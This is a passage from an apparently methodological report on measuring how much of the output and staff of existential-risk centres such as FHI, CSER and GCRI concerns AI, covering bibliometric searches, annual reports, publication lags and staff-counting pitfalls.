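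Some well-known papers on AI risk that do use the phrases are also missing from the clusters, because their references overlapped too little with those of the other papers or because OpenAlex recorded their references wrongly or not at all. They include Joe Carlsmith's 2022 analysis of AI as an existential risk and Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence that AI systems might seek power. However, restoring the relevant documents in this unconnected group would not necessarily raise AI's share, because most of them were general works.

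Work on other risks is missing for similar reasons. Nuclear war has no cluster, although scientists have studied it since 1945. They had their own field long before the term "global catastrophic risk" came into use, and have had little reason to adopt it. The search even missed a paper Jehn co-wrote on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because the paper contains neither phrase. The collection also has very little on ecosystem collapse, probably because a large research community already studies it under other names. Jehn and colleagues observe that dangers discussed mainly in the past two decades, such as AI, are more likely to be connected to the literature on catastrophic risk.

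These omissions can change the AI share a great deal. In the imaginary year with 160 documents, 40 of them on AI, adding 100 technical papers on AI safety that don't use the search phrases would raise the share from 25 to 54 per cent. Adding 100 papers on nuclear winter instead would lower it to 15 per cent. The figure of a quarter describes only the literature that calls itself research on existential or global catastrophic risk, and searches using other terms give very different results. The review cites a 2020 study by Boyd and Wilson, who looked for existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library and found that 69 per cent of the mentions concerned nuclear war.

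### From the field to the centres

This literature can't be divided by centre without further work, because OpenAlex mainly records universities and doesn't break them down into institutes. A paper from FHI appears under Oxford and one from CSER under Cambridge. Finding the centres' share of the AI cluster would require matching author names to staff lists for each year.

The list of the most prolific authors gives only a partial view of the literature. Seth Baum of GCRI and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have written the most documents in the collection. Baum dominates the foundations cluster, and many of the others on the list write mainly about food security. Jehn and colleagues found that many of these authors work at ALLFED, GCRI or CSER, or worked at FHI before it closed. Small groups produce most of the papers on foundations and food security, they found, while a wider range of people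 write the papers in the other clusters, including AI.

This suggests that much of the AI quarter of the literature comes from people outside the four centres who usually work on other subjects and write only a paper or two on AI as an existential risk. If so, AI's share of output could have risen or fallen at any one centre even though it stayed stable across the field. But the list ranks people by number of documents, so it favours prolific writers of journal articles and would underrate an institute like FHI, which put years of AI work into books and technical reports.

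### The authors and their referees

Five of the nine authors work at organisations the review covers. Jehn and Laura Cook are at ALLFED, and Constantin Arnscheidt, Lalitha Sundaram and Luke Kemp are at CSER. Baum and Denkenberger, the two most prolific authors in the collection, commented on drafts. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, funded the research.

The team knows the literature well, as judging clusters requires. It also has an interest in its recommendation that other risks get more attention, though it adds that it isn't arguing for less research on AI. ALLFED in particular would benefit if funders agreed. That interest had limited room to affect the AI share, because a program assigned documents to clusters by their references before anyone read them. The team could still influence the share when it decided which clusters to discard, because removing each irrelevant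 cluster raised AI's share of what was left.

The journal published the reports of two anonymous referees on the preprint by Jehn and colleagues. The first, in January 2025, called the methods solid but noted that the analysis relies heavily on "subjective" evaluation, so a second team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. The second, in March 2025, called it potentially misleading that the draft traced AI's prominence to the origins of the field. Bostrom's 2002 article has only one paragraph on AI, and the 2008 book he edited with Ćirković has one chapter on it and much more on nuclear and natural risks. In the referee's view, the focus on AI came later, after people had studied the subject more, and is very unlikely to change.

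In response, Jehn and colleagues added a passage on the anti-nuclear movements after the Second World War. In the final article they concede that AI was a side issue in 2002, but still hold that much of the early work under the name of existential risk gave it major attention. The disagreement matters for the claim about the centres because, if the referee is right, the field turned to AI some time after 2008, which would fit Sandberg's date of January 2011 for FHI. However, the referee gave no count, and there were so few documents in those years that a count might not settle the matter.

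Neither referee asked for AI's share by year or for a second group to sort the clusters independently. The editor requested minor revisions from Jehn and colleagues and accepted the article on 27 April 2025. Peer review improved the article's account of the field's history but did little to test the figure of a quarter.

### The crowd-sourced bibliography

An older project took almost the opposite approach and had people read abstracts one by one. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020) describes The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography that the team ran from CSER and updated every month.

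They searched Scopus, a commercial catalogue of mostly journal articles, for 29 phrases in titles, abstracts and keywords, from "existential risk" to "doomsday" and "end of the world". They also searched the reference lists for eight of the phrases. None of the phrases names a particular danger, so the search doesn't favour AI directly. By 31 August 2018, they had collected 12,635 publications, and 51 volunteers had judged 10,001 of them. A publication counted as relevant if it was explicitly about a risk that could kill at least about 10 million people, end civilisation or cause human extinction. At least one volunteer marked 2,313 of the judged publications, or 23 per cent, as relevant.

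| | Jehn and colleagues | Shackelford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | OpenAlex | Scopus |
| Search phrases | 2 | 29, plus 8 of these in reference lists |
| Data up to | 3 July 2024 | 31 August 2018 |
| Documents found | 3,437 | 12,635 |
| Documents kept | 1,105 | 2,313 of the 10,001 judged |
| How a document gets its topic | Shared references put it in one cluster | Volunteers tag it with one or more types of risk |

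The volunteers often disagreed about which publications were relevant. Two or more people judged 5,961 of the publications, and they agreed 87 per cent of the time, mostly on what to leave out. Among the 1,722 that at least one person thought relevant, they agreed only 56 per cent of the time. Only 628 had two or more votes for relevance.

Agreement among the volunteers was significantly above average for papers on AI, biotechnology, climate change, biological disasters and disasters from space, but not for papers on ecosystem failure, geological disasters or war and terrorism. A bibliography that required two votes would therefore probably have a higher share of AI papers than one that required a single vote, and a lower share of papers on subjects such as war. Shackelford and colleagues warn that researchers could come to think of the more recognisable risks as the field itself and marginalise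 the others. They add that the volunteers were not a random sample, and eight of the 19 who judged at least 500 publications were from CSER.

The team also trained a neural network to predict relevance from the first 200 words of an abstract. At its most inclusive setting, the network found 96 per cent of the relevant publications in a test set, but only 24 per cent of those it flagged were relevant. At its strictest setting, it found about 50 per cent of the relevant publications, and about 50 per cent of those it flagged were relevant. The project uses the network to choose new publications to email to its volunteers, and a person checks each publication before it is added to the bibliography. A count of AI papers based on the network's output alone would include many irrelevant publications.

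TERRA could in principle support a better yearly series than the clusters, since people labelled the topics and a paper can carry several labels. But the 2020 article gives only one total for each type of risk up to August 2018, so it cannot show a trend in AI's share. Even the trend in the field's size is uncertain. Jehn and colleagues report that the TERRA data mirror the growth they found, but Shackelford and colleagues were surprised that publications seemed to rise rapidly after 2000 and fall rapidly after 2010. The apparent fall could partly reflect the 21 per cent of search results that nobody had yet judged, though volunteers saw the abstracts in random order, so the unjudged results should be spread evenly over the years.

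The two projects are also less independent than their methods suggest. Kemp and Sundaram worked on both, and Denkenberger, who co-wrote the earlier article, commented on the later review. Agreement between the two projects about AI's share would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement with a team that had no ties to the centres.

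## Publications of the individual centres

AI has made up about a quarter of the literature on catastrophic risk for more than a decade, but its share of an individual centre's output could still have risen or fallen. The most direct evidence is each centre's own list of publications. In GCRI's lists, which are the most complete, AI's share rises steeply and then falls. FHI and CSER published far more, but their records are patchier.

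### GCRI's annual reports

At the end of each year from 2018 to 2024, Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director, wrote a report describing the institute's new publications one by one. His summaries are detailed enough for a coder to apply the main-topic rule without reading the papers.

| Year | New publications | Mainly on AI | AI share | AI share without popular articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
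| 2019 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 2020 | 7 | 3 | 43% | 60% |
| 2021 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 2022 | 9 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 11% | 0% or 20% |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| **All years** | **43** | **17 or 18** | **40% or 42%** | **46% or 49%** |

The last column is needed because Baum counted essays and blog posts for general readers as publications from 2019 to 2022 but listed them under outreach in 2018 and 2023. Leaving them out of every year raises the AI share by 17 points in 2020 but doesn't change the pattern over the seven years.

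For 2023, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reported only a policy report covering all hazards and a paper on nuclear winter as a threat to public health. Its master list, *Publications*, also includes a two-page comment by Baum and his colleague Andrea Owe on widening the idea of "AI for people", dated April 2023, which appears in none of the annual reports. Adding it would raise AI's share for 2023 from zero to one in three.

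All nine of GCRI's 2021 publications are plainly about AI. In the centre's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), Baum describes papers on certifying AI systems, on how corporations govern AI and on collective action to avoid dangerous AI races, along with four items on AI and the natural world. He attributes the focus on AI to funding from the donor Gordon Irlam. Not all of this work is about catastrophe in the usual sense. One paper deals largely with AI in farming, where a few companies could come to control the analysis of environmental data and a cyberattack could do widespread damage.

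The series stops at 2024. GCRI has since moved to a new website, and the old one has no annual report for 2025. Baum's personal website lists only selected articles, so it cannot replace an annual report.

### A year of AI research with almost no AI papers

The oddest row in the table is 2022. In GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), Baum writes that the year's research "focused heavily on AI risk and related ethics issues". Of the nine publications he lists, two are about nuclear war and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, two are about the ethics of expanding into space, and one each is about climate change, natural hazards and islands of safety in a pandemic. Another is a review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

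Only the ninth, a survey of theories about the value of nonhuman things, could be counted as a paper about AI. It covers artificial as well as natural entities, and Baum names the creation of AI as one of four issues to which the theories apply, along with global warming, deforestation and space expansion. It therefore meets the any-mention rule but probably not the main-topic rule. GCRI itself leaves the survey off *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that collects its work on the subject.

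Baum's statement and his list can both be accurate. Four of the nine items were essays or posts, which take weeks rather than years to write. He published two of them in March 2022, within a month of the invasion, and he calls the year's work "an unexpected turn". Much of the AI work went into things other than publications. GCRI took part in three policy efforts that year, all about AI: a technical standard on how organisations should govern it, a US government framework for managing its risks, and an update of the US plan for AI research. AI projects that Irlam had funded in late 2021 were also still under way.

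In GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), Baum calls AI the "primary focus" because most of the funding was for AI, yet only one of that year's five publications was about it. He explains that many of the papers the team had worked on that year were still in peer review, and he thought the team had been too cautious about releasing work. Three of the seven publications in 2020 were about AI, as were all nine in 2021.

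The AI research of 2022 was followed by no AI items in the 2023 report and only two in the 2024 one, so a coder can't correct for the delay just by shifting the series a year or two. By then GCRI had shrunk from five people to two and then to one. Some projects may have ended when the people working on them left, although Baum doesn't say so. He had also begun to spend more of his time speaking to the public about catastrophic risks of every kind.

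### The lag between work and publication

GCRI's reports are unusual in describing unfinished work too, so it is possible to compare what the institute was researching with what it was publishing. In 2018 two of its six published papers were about AI. Of the six projects in progress that GCRI described in the same report, four were about AI:

- a study of expert opinion on AI risk
- an analysis of military uses of AI
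- a new survey of projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of thinking about as well as people)
- work on the ethics of AI

The other two were about the ethics of space exploration and the use of nuclear explosives against asteroids. So AI accounted for a third of the 2018 publications but two-thirds of the unfinished projects.

These projects took very different lengths of time to appear. The survey of general-intelligence projects came out as a technical report with a 2020 number, and Baum listed it among the publications of 2021. Baum first wrote about asteroids and nuclear explosives in a short article in 2015, did some work on a full paper in 2016 and 2017, and published it in November 2019. He had spent "significant time" on military AI, but no title on GCRI's master list up to 2024 matches that project.

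As with FHI's reports, some of GCRI's papers have more than one date. Baum's article on whose values should guide an AI system is dated 2018 on the institute's AI page and 2020 on its master list. The annual report lists a chapter on what AI policy can learn from other global risks as a 2019 publication, but the book that contains it came out in 2022. Likewise, a comment on AI and environmental ethics is counted under 2021 but came out in 2023.

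GCRI's AI share for 2022 depends heavily on which date is used. By official publication date, GCRI had only two academic articles that year, the chapter on lessons for AI and the survey of nonhuman value. That makes the AI share 50 or 100 per cent, compared with 0 or 11 per cent in the annual report. Three of the academic items that Baum reported in 2022, on natural risks, pandemic refuges and space, are dated 2023. The share for any single year is not very reliable at a centre this small.

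### GCRI since 2013

The master list goes back further than the annual reports and separates academic articles from comments, reviews and popular pieces. The table groups the articles by official date and counts three that were still awaiting their journal issue as 2024. The survey of nonhuman value and a 2017 chapter on legal liability for robots are doubtful cases, though GCRI classes the chapter as AI.

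| Period | Articles on AI | Other articles | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 0 | 19 | 0% |
| 2017–2019 | 8 or 9 | 12 or 11 | 40% or 45% |
| 2020–2022 | 11 or 12 | 2 or 1 | 85% or 92% |
| 2023–2024 | 2 | 8 | 20% |

GCRI's zero in the top row is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of its articles had a one-in-four chance of being about AI, matching the share in the field as a whole, the probability of none among 19 would be 0.75¹⁹, or about 0.4 per cent. Four of the 19 were about nuclear war or nuclear winter. The rest covered subjects including food supply after a disaster, refuges, geoengineering, bioengineering and the sending of signals into space.

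GCRI's count under the any-mention rule would start above zero. In 2013 Baum asked in a commentary for *Scientific American*'s blogs whether AI was the defining issue for humanity. In 2016 GCRI issued a working paper on promoting safe AI, which a journal published in 2017. A 2014 article on "risky emerging technologies" may well discuss AI too.

The rise came in 2017, when five or six of GCRI's eight articles were about AI. GCRI's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* announces a grant for a project on artificial superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute's first round in 2015. The rise fits a two-year lag after that grant. The project team included Tony Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who published a paper with Baum in 2017 on why experts disagree about superintelligence. So the idea of a turn in 2015 is roughly right for GCRI's research, though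 the change appears in its publications two years later.

GCRI published nearly five articles a year on subjects other than AI in 2013–2016 and four a year in 2017–2019, but only one or two in total in 2020–2022. In those three years, AI work replaced work on other subjects rather than adding to it. Afterwards the other subjects recovered to four articles a year and AI fell back to one, the reverse of the second turn to AI that people usually describe. The release of ChatGPT still had some influence, since one of the two AI articles from 2024 assesses the risk that large language models (systems trained on text, like the one behind ChatGPT) could take over the world.

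GCRI's popular writing did not follow this pattern. The master list has 52 popular articles from 2012 to 2023. Judging by their titles, six (12 per cent) are about AI, or seven counting a piece on uploaded brains. Fifteen date from 2015, the year of the supposed turn. Most of these are about nuclear weapons, nuclear power or nuclear winter, and two are about killer robots.

### FHI before and after January 2011

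FHI's staff of four produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, a total of 88 publications. Sandberg takes these figures from an early report to the university, and admits that a fair amount of this work may have been written to satisfy grants rather than to pursue the institute's own priorities. FHI depended at the time on academic funders, who wanted recognisable academic topics, so its publication list is an imperfect guide to what its staff cared about.

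FHI's main topic was the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs or technology to improve people's abilities. By 2010 that programme was winding down, and the staff had concluded that catastrophic risk and AI would matter more over the following years. FHI members had long talked about the dangers of AI, but Sandberg says this wasn't yet a core part of their academic research.

He traces the start of the pivot to the Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011, FHI's first conference explicitly about AI, whose participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A second conference followed in December 2012, alongside an existing conference on artificial general intelligence, and FHI hosted a meeting on the philosophy and theory of AI in September 2013. A study group that read drafts of Bostrom's book also produced papers.

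Publications from before 2011 support this date. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology of the institute, records its most notable publications. Between December 2005 and March 2011 it has 12:

| Subject | Publications |
|---|---|
| Human enhancement | 4 |
| Catastrophic risk in general | 3 |
| Philosophy, methods and world government | 4 |
| Copying a brain into software | 1 |
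| AI as the main topic | 0 |

Under the any-mention rule, at least one of the 12 works counts, because the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks has a chapter on AI. Two count if brain emulation is included. If a quarter of FHI's notable work had been about AI, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 12 would be about 3 per cent. The list is not a random sample, though, because the compilers included items that FHI had featured or that outsiders had discussed. Only three of the entries fall in the period when FHI produced its 88 items.

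FHI issued three annual or achievement reports in its early years, but the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* found none for 2011 to 2015. Reports from those years would be the most useful, because the AI share should have climbed then. The remaining source is the archive's list of numbered technical reports from 2012 onwards, of which 29 to 48 per cent are about AI, depending on the counting rule. The rise from zero in the notable publications to about a third in the technical reports agrees with Sandberg's account, but its size is unknown because the two lists contain different kinds of work.

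FHI continued to publish on subjects other than AI. Sandberg mentions about a dozen works from 2013 to 2022 in which AI is not the main subject, in the text and footnotes of his chapter on existential risk. They include an estimate of the natural rate of human extinction based on the fossil record, an economic model of growth and risk, and Bostrom's argument that some future technology might devastate any civilisation that discovers it. Several of them, including *The Precipice*, discuss AI as one danger among others.

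The contents page of Sandberg's history gives another rough measure of AI's share of FHI's research over the institute's whole life. Of the 33 pages on research, eight (24 per cent) cover AI safety and AI governance. Including digital minds and brain emulation brings the total to about a third. Biological risk has one page, although FHI had a team working on it that was busy during the pandemic. Sandberg's own interests presumably influenced how he allocated the pages, but he is better known for work on brain emulation and the distant future than on AI safety, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's role.

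Some of the work is hard to classify. A programme that began at Oxford in 2011, and that Sandberg counts as an FHI project, led to a famous paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that automation threatens 47 per cent of jobs. Their subject, "computerisation", overlaps with AI but has little to do with existential risk. The journal version is dated 2017, and by then the research had moved to a separate Oxford programme on employment. A coder could reasonably count it as an FHI paper on AI for 2017 or leave it out.

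FHI's publications offer almost no evidence about the supposed turn to AI after 2022. The papers carried over from its old website to the archive date from no later than 2021, and after that there are only a few numbered reports, the last of them Sandberg's history. FHI's late programme on digital minds, which studied what sentient AI would mean for ethics and policy, would probably have added to the AI count. Its work on the limits of what any future intelligence could achieve would have been very hard to classify. A fair list for 2022 to 2024 would have to start from the publication records of individual researchers, many of whom had already left.

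### CSER

The four research areas in CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, which covers May to September 2020, are a natural way to classify papers. A paper belongs to AI, biology or the environment if that is its main subject, and is cross-cutting if it covers several risks or risk in general.

The clearest single sample comes from CSER's *Four Month Report October 2019* (2020), which covers October 2019 to January 2020. In those four months the centre published six peer-reviewed papers:

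| Paper | Topic |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic-risk bibliography that updates itself | Cross-cutting |
| Methods for estimating global catastrophic risk | Cross-cutting |
| The ethics of human extinction | Cross-cutting |
| The decline of the Roman Empire | Cross-cutting |
| Disaster response policy | Cross-cutting |
| When AI researchers should publish their work | AI |

One of the six papers, or 17 per cent, is about AI. A search of titles for "machine learning" would wrongly count the bibliography by Shackelford and colleagues as well, doubling the AI share to 33 per cent.

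If these six papers were a random sample of CSER's work, the true AI share could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent. They may not be all it published in the period, since CSER presented them as highlights, and at that rate it would publish only 18 papers a year, well below its usual 30 or 40.

Five of the six papers in the sample concern risk in general, and none is mainly about pandemics or the environment. Comparing only the named risks would leave out those five and put AI's share at 100 per cent. The main alternative to AI at CSER that winter was the general study of catastrophe, whereas the claim that a centre "turned to AI" suggests that AI displaced work on pandemics or climate change.

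For other years there are only isolated items. CSER published hardly anything before its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in 2015. One early example is *Unprecedented technological risks*, a 2014 FHI report that CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with six others. It treats emerging technologies as a group.

*Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) examines what drives global and existential catastrophes. CSER published it jointly with the UN's disaster-risk office and two other bodies, after ChatGPT's release. Neither this report nor the earlier one is mainly about AI, but two reports nine years apart are too few to show CSER's average output, and whether its AI share rose after 2015 or after 2022 remains an open question. Answering it would mean sorting about a hundred abstracts, from three full years of papers (for example 2016, 2020 and 2025),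 by the rule above.

### An outside check on the number of AI papers

From 2016 to 2021, a writer who posts as Larks published an annual review of research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), with the papers sorted by organisation. Larks had no stake in how the centres describe themselves, so a coder could use the reviews to check for missed AI papers from FHI, CSER or GCRI.

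Reviews of AI research can be used to check only how many AI papers a centre published. They would not normally list papers on volcanoes or nuclear winter, so they can't be used to calculate the AI share of a centre's output. If Larks listed twice as many FHI papers in one year as in an earlier year, FHI might have shifted towards AI or simply doubled in size.

The definition is also narrower than "work on AI". GCRI's paper on farming data is about AI by any sensible rule, but a reviewer of alignment research could reasonably exclude it. A coder will therefore probably find more AI papers than Larks did, and the informative cases are papers that Larks listed and the coder did not. The reviews end before ChatGPT's release, so they are evidence only about the earlier of the two supposed turns.

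### What a count of publications leaves out

A book that took five years to write and a two-page comment each add one item to a publication count. *Superintelligence* is the extreme case, since several years of work on AI by FHI's director appear as one item in 2014. Any study that covers FHI should list its books separately.

Weighting articles by length can raise or lower AI's share. GCRI gives page numbers for seven of its eight academic articles from 2017, the year its AI work surged. Four of the seven (57 per cent) are about AI if the chapter on robots and liability is not counted as AI. They take up 50 of the 103 pages, or 49 per cent, because the longest piece is a general assessment of catastrophic risk. The eighth article is a survey of projects to build artificial general intelligence. If it was long, it could easily push AI's share of the pages above its share of the articles.

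Citations take even longer than publications to reflect a change of subject. In 2011, the year FHI turned to AI, its most cited article was a 2009 paper on the ethics of improving human thinking, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. A count weighted by citations would have made FHI look focused on human enhancement just as it was leaving the subject.

Shared authorship creates a different problem, since several centres can claim the same work. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, which GCRI counted among its six papers of 2018, had 14 authors, including Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Adding up the centres' lists would count it twice. FHI's history lists *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain should prepare for extreme risks, as an FHI contribution, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published it and CSER also has a page for it.

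One way to count co-authored papers is to credit each centre in proportion to its share of the authors. GCRI would then get one-fourteenth of a paper for Baum's part in *Long-term trajectories*, and its output for 2018 would fall from 6 papers to 5.07. The two AI papers, which Baum wrote alone, would rise from 33 to 39 per cent of the total. For 2021, AI's share would stay at 100 per cent, but the nine publications would count as 5.8 if only GCRI staff were credited to the institute. One of the nine had 15 authors, led by a researcher in Stockholm, and Baum was the only one from GCRI. The institute encourages such collaboration because research on catastrophic risk draws on many disciplines.

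In the same four months that CSER published its six papers, it also published six policy reports, including a map of how the world governs global catastrophic risk. A count of only journal articles would miss half of that output. Some centres' reports are also easy to miss because they carry another body's name, as *Future Proof* does.

Finally, some work is never published, and this may affect AI more than other subjects. In 2021, GCRI interviewed people about when to discuss artificial general intelligence with policymakers, because raising awareness might encourage some governments or companies to build it carelessly. Baum had not resolved the question by the end of the year and published nothing on it. Much of the institute's AI policy work in 2018 also took place in private conversations with congressional staff. Papers on nuclear winter do not raise the same worry about encouraging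 dangerous work, so a count of publications probably understates AI's share of the centres' work.

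## Staff positions

Papers appear a year or more after the work on them begins, and some work never becomes a paper. Staff lists can show a change of direction sooner, because a centre that wants to do more on AI usually has to hire people for it first, as FHI did from 2011. But the centres kept better records of their publications than of their staff, and most job titles don't name a subject.

### How to count posts

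The best source is the Internet Archive's old copies of a centre's team page. Using the copy from the same month each year, a coder records every name, title and stated subject, and codes each post by the main-topic rule. Annual reports are almost as good if they name the staff. Neither source will list anyone who arrived and left between two snapshots.

Job advertisements are much weaker evidence. *Research Fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute*, on PhilJobs, offered three fellowships and left the specialism open, so it doesn't show whether the new fellows would work on AI. Advertised jobs may also go unfilled, and some people join without an advertisement. CSER's *Careers* page listed no vacancies in January 2025 but invited researchers to send in their CVs.

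Operations staff have no research subject, so it's better to leave them out when calculating a centre's AI share. Otherwise, hiring an accountant would lower the share even if the centre's research hadn't changed. For example, a centre with 15 researchers on AI, 15 on other subjects and 10 operations staff has an AI share of 50 per cent if the operations staff are left out and 38 per cent if they are counted.

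Research and operations staff can be hard to separate. A photograph in Sandberg's history of FHI shows nine people from the institute's Governance of AI Program, including Bostrom, who ran the whole institute, and Tanya Singh. Singh held several operations jobs and was at times Bostrom's executive assistant, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's magazine article about the closure. The team therefore has nine members or seven, depending on whether Bostrom and Singh are counted.

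Part-time posts should count as fractions. GCRI had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers in 2018, who would have appeared on a team page as at least two names. Hours can also change while the list of names stays the same, as when Oxford suspended Bostrom for part of 2023 and barred him from any FHI business while he was still the director.

Many researchers at Oxford and Cambridge belong to two centres. *Nick Bostrom*, a page on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, lists Toby Ord as a research associate of both FHI and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The two centres shared offices in FHI's early years. If each centre counts him in full, he is counted twice in the combined total. Counting him as half a post at each is a reasonable default when nobody knows how he divided his time.

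Some people on a centre's list were never its employees. The Future of Humanity Institute's page of past researchers lists four research fellows and three research associates. One associate, Peter Taylor, had spent 25 years in the London insurance market, and another, Guy Kahane, was deputy director of the Uehiro Centre. Counting the associates would raise the total from four to seven. Visitors, interns and volunteers would also inflate the staff count, so they and the associates belong in a separate column.

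The hardest positions to code are those of researchers who change subject. Sandberg counts Stuart Armstrong as an AI safety researcher from 2011, but a month after joining FHI he posted his theory of choice for Sleeping Beauty, which has nothing to do with AI. The Conversation's *Stuart Armstrong*, a short biography, lists AI as one of four research subjects. Foresight Institute's *Stuart Armstrong* puts AI safety first and lists anthropic probability and the comparison of existential risks as past interests. A coder who used divided credit would count him as a quarter of an AI position based on the first biography and well over half based on the second.

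Each post is best coded separately for each year, using the biography from that year. Using people's latest biographies for their whole careers would count some of them as AI researchers before they took up the subject.

### FHI

FHI began with three salaried researchers besides the director. Its page of past researchers describes the subjects of four early fellows:

- two worked mainly on human enhancement
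- one worked on global catastrophic risk
- one worked on the philosophy of mind and moral psychology

None of these appointees worked on AI. That doesn't prove FHI lacked interest in AI, because members of the wider philosophy faculty sat on the appointment panels, and Sandberg writes that FHI sometimes had to choose people whose work would make sense to them.

The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki, records when research fellows joined and can substitute for a series of team pages up to 2016.

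| Joined | Research fellows | Mainly on AI | Possibly on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011–2012 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2013–2016 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| **All years** | **17** | **3** | **2** |

Armstrong, Daniel Dewey and Owain Evans clearly count as AI fellows. Carl Frey, who studied the automation of jobs, and Vincent Müller, whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of FHI's AI conferences, are doubtful cases. AI therefore accounts for 18 per cent of the fellows, or 29 per cent if the doubtful cases are included.

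The list fits a turn in 2011 and does not support one in 2015. Of the seven fellows who joined in 2015 and 2016, only Evans worked mainly on AI. The others studied subjects such as population ethics, systemic risk in insurance, biosecurity and the foundations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available.

However, the list omits Jan Leike, an AI researcher who appears elsewhere on the same wiki as an FHI speaker at a 2016 meeting. Including him would raise AI's share of the 2015–2016 intake from one in seven to two in eight. The list also omits Toby Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler, both senior researchers.

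A list of arrivals does not show who was there on a given day, but AI's share of the research fellows can be roughly estimated for two dates. At the end of 2006, none of the four fellows worked on AI. By the end of 2012, two of the seven who had joined had definitely left, and two more left at unknown dates, before or after then. Sandberg, Armstrong and Dewey remained, and perhaps the two whose leaving dates are unknown, so AI's share was between two in five and two in three. Counting Ord would lower both figures.

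The wiki's later entries are less reliable. According to the wiki, FHI expanded its Research Scholars Programme in September 2022, although by all other accounts the institute could barely hire at the time. It also describes a 2021 report about language for intelligent machines as a method for assessing national risks.

FHI grew quickly from 2017. Allan Dafoe arrived to set up the Governance of AI Program, which became its largest team. FHI also set up a biosafety team, and in 2018 it started the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. It also began funding doctoral students from almost every part of the university. With these people on the staff list, AI's share of the staff could have fallen even as the number of AI posts rose.

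FHI's peak of around 40 staff excludes a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. Neither Sandberg nor Ough gives the size of the AI governance team at that point. It was the largest team, but if the 40 had formed five teams, the largest could have had nine members or more than twenty. A count of AI staff would also have to include the people working on technical AI safety.

Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020, with occasional exceptions made by the university. He writes that by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. The fall had at least two causes, since the AI governance team left in 2021 and the freeze stopped FHI from replacing other people. A freeze especially affects a scheme like the Research Scholars Programme, whose two-year posts disappear unless new people are hired. Some of the lost posts were therefore probably not on AI.

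Ough relies mostly on former FHI staff, because the university gave him only a brief statement and the faculty's chair declined to comment. The magazine he wrote for also takes money from FHI's largest donor. These ties matter for judging who was to blame, but they give him no obvious reason to distort the headcount.

### The spin-out effect

When a team leaves a centre to form its own organisation, the share of the centre's staff working on AI can fall sharply even though nobody has changed subject. For example, if a centre has 40 staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak, and half of them work on AI, the departure of 15 AI staff to form an AI-only organisation would cut the centre's AI share from 50% to 20%.

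| | Staff | On AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre before the split | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Centre after the split | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| New AI-only body | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Both after the split | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The same 40 people are doing the same work as before. Looking only at the centre would suggest that it had turned sharply away from AI, while looking only at the new body might suggest that the field had turned towards it.

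To combine the two bodies, a coder has to divide their total AI staff by their total staff. Averaging the two shares gives 60 per cent, which is wrong because it gives 15 people the same weight as 25. Support staff can also distort the combined figure. If a new AI-only body hires five administrators and the coder counts them as AI staff, the combined share rises from 50 per cent (20 of 40) to 56 per cent (25 of 45) without any new researchers.

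The two bodies may also grow at different speeds. If the AI-only body doubles to 30 positions while the centre stays at 25, the combined AI share is 35 out of 55, or 64 per cent, but the centre's own share is still 20 per cent. The shift towards AI is real, but it happens entirely outside the centre.

Something similar happened at Oxford, because the AI governance team, GovAI, could hire after leaving the university, while FHI mostly could not. In 2025 GovAI formed two research groups, one on how AI companies manage risk and one on how AI might help people cause harm, for example with biological weapons.

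Even GovAI's staff figures depend on whom they include. It took on 11 new research scholars in 2025 and gave three former scholars more permanent posts, yet its research team grew only from 11 to 17. Either several people left or the total of 17 doesn't include every scholar. GovAI also hosted 74 fellows, who each worked full-time for three months. That adds up to 18.5 years of work (74 × 3/12), slightly more than a team of 17 does in a year. Counting each fellow as a full member of staff would make the research team look about five times its size.

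Whether to combine GovAI with FHI depends on the question. To find out whether FHI changed its priorities as an institution, a coder should count FHI alone and mark GovAI's departure in 2021 as a break in the series. To find out what happened to the researchers FHI had brought together, it makes more sense to count both, at least for the first few years. The combined figure is of little use by 2025, because FHI no longer existed and GovAI had hired many people who had never worked at FHI.

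After FHI closed, its staff also dispersed individually. According to Ough, Armstrong co-founded an AI safety company, Drexler continued working on AI governance and strategy, Ord moved to AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and Sandberg joined a new centre for the study of the long-term future. Three of these four senior researchers now work on AI, including Ord, whose best-known book is about existential risk in general. Four prominent people are not a representative sample of FHI's staff, but a count of broad-mandate centres would miss the three who work on AI.

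### CSER

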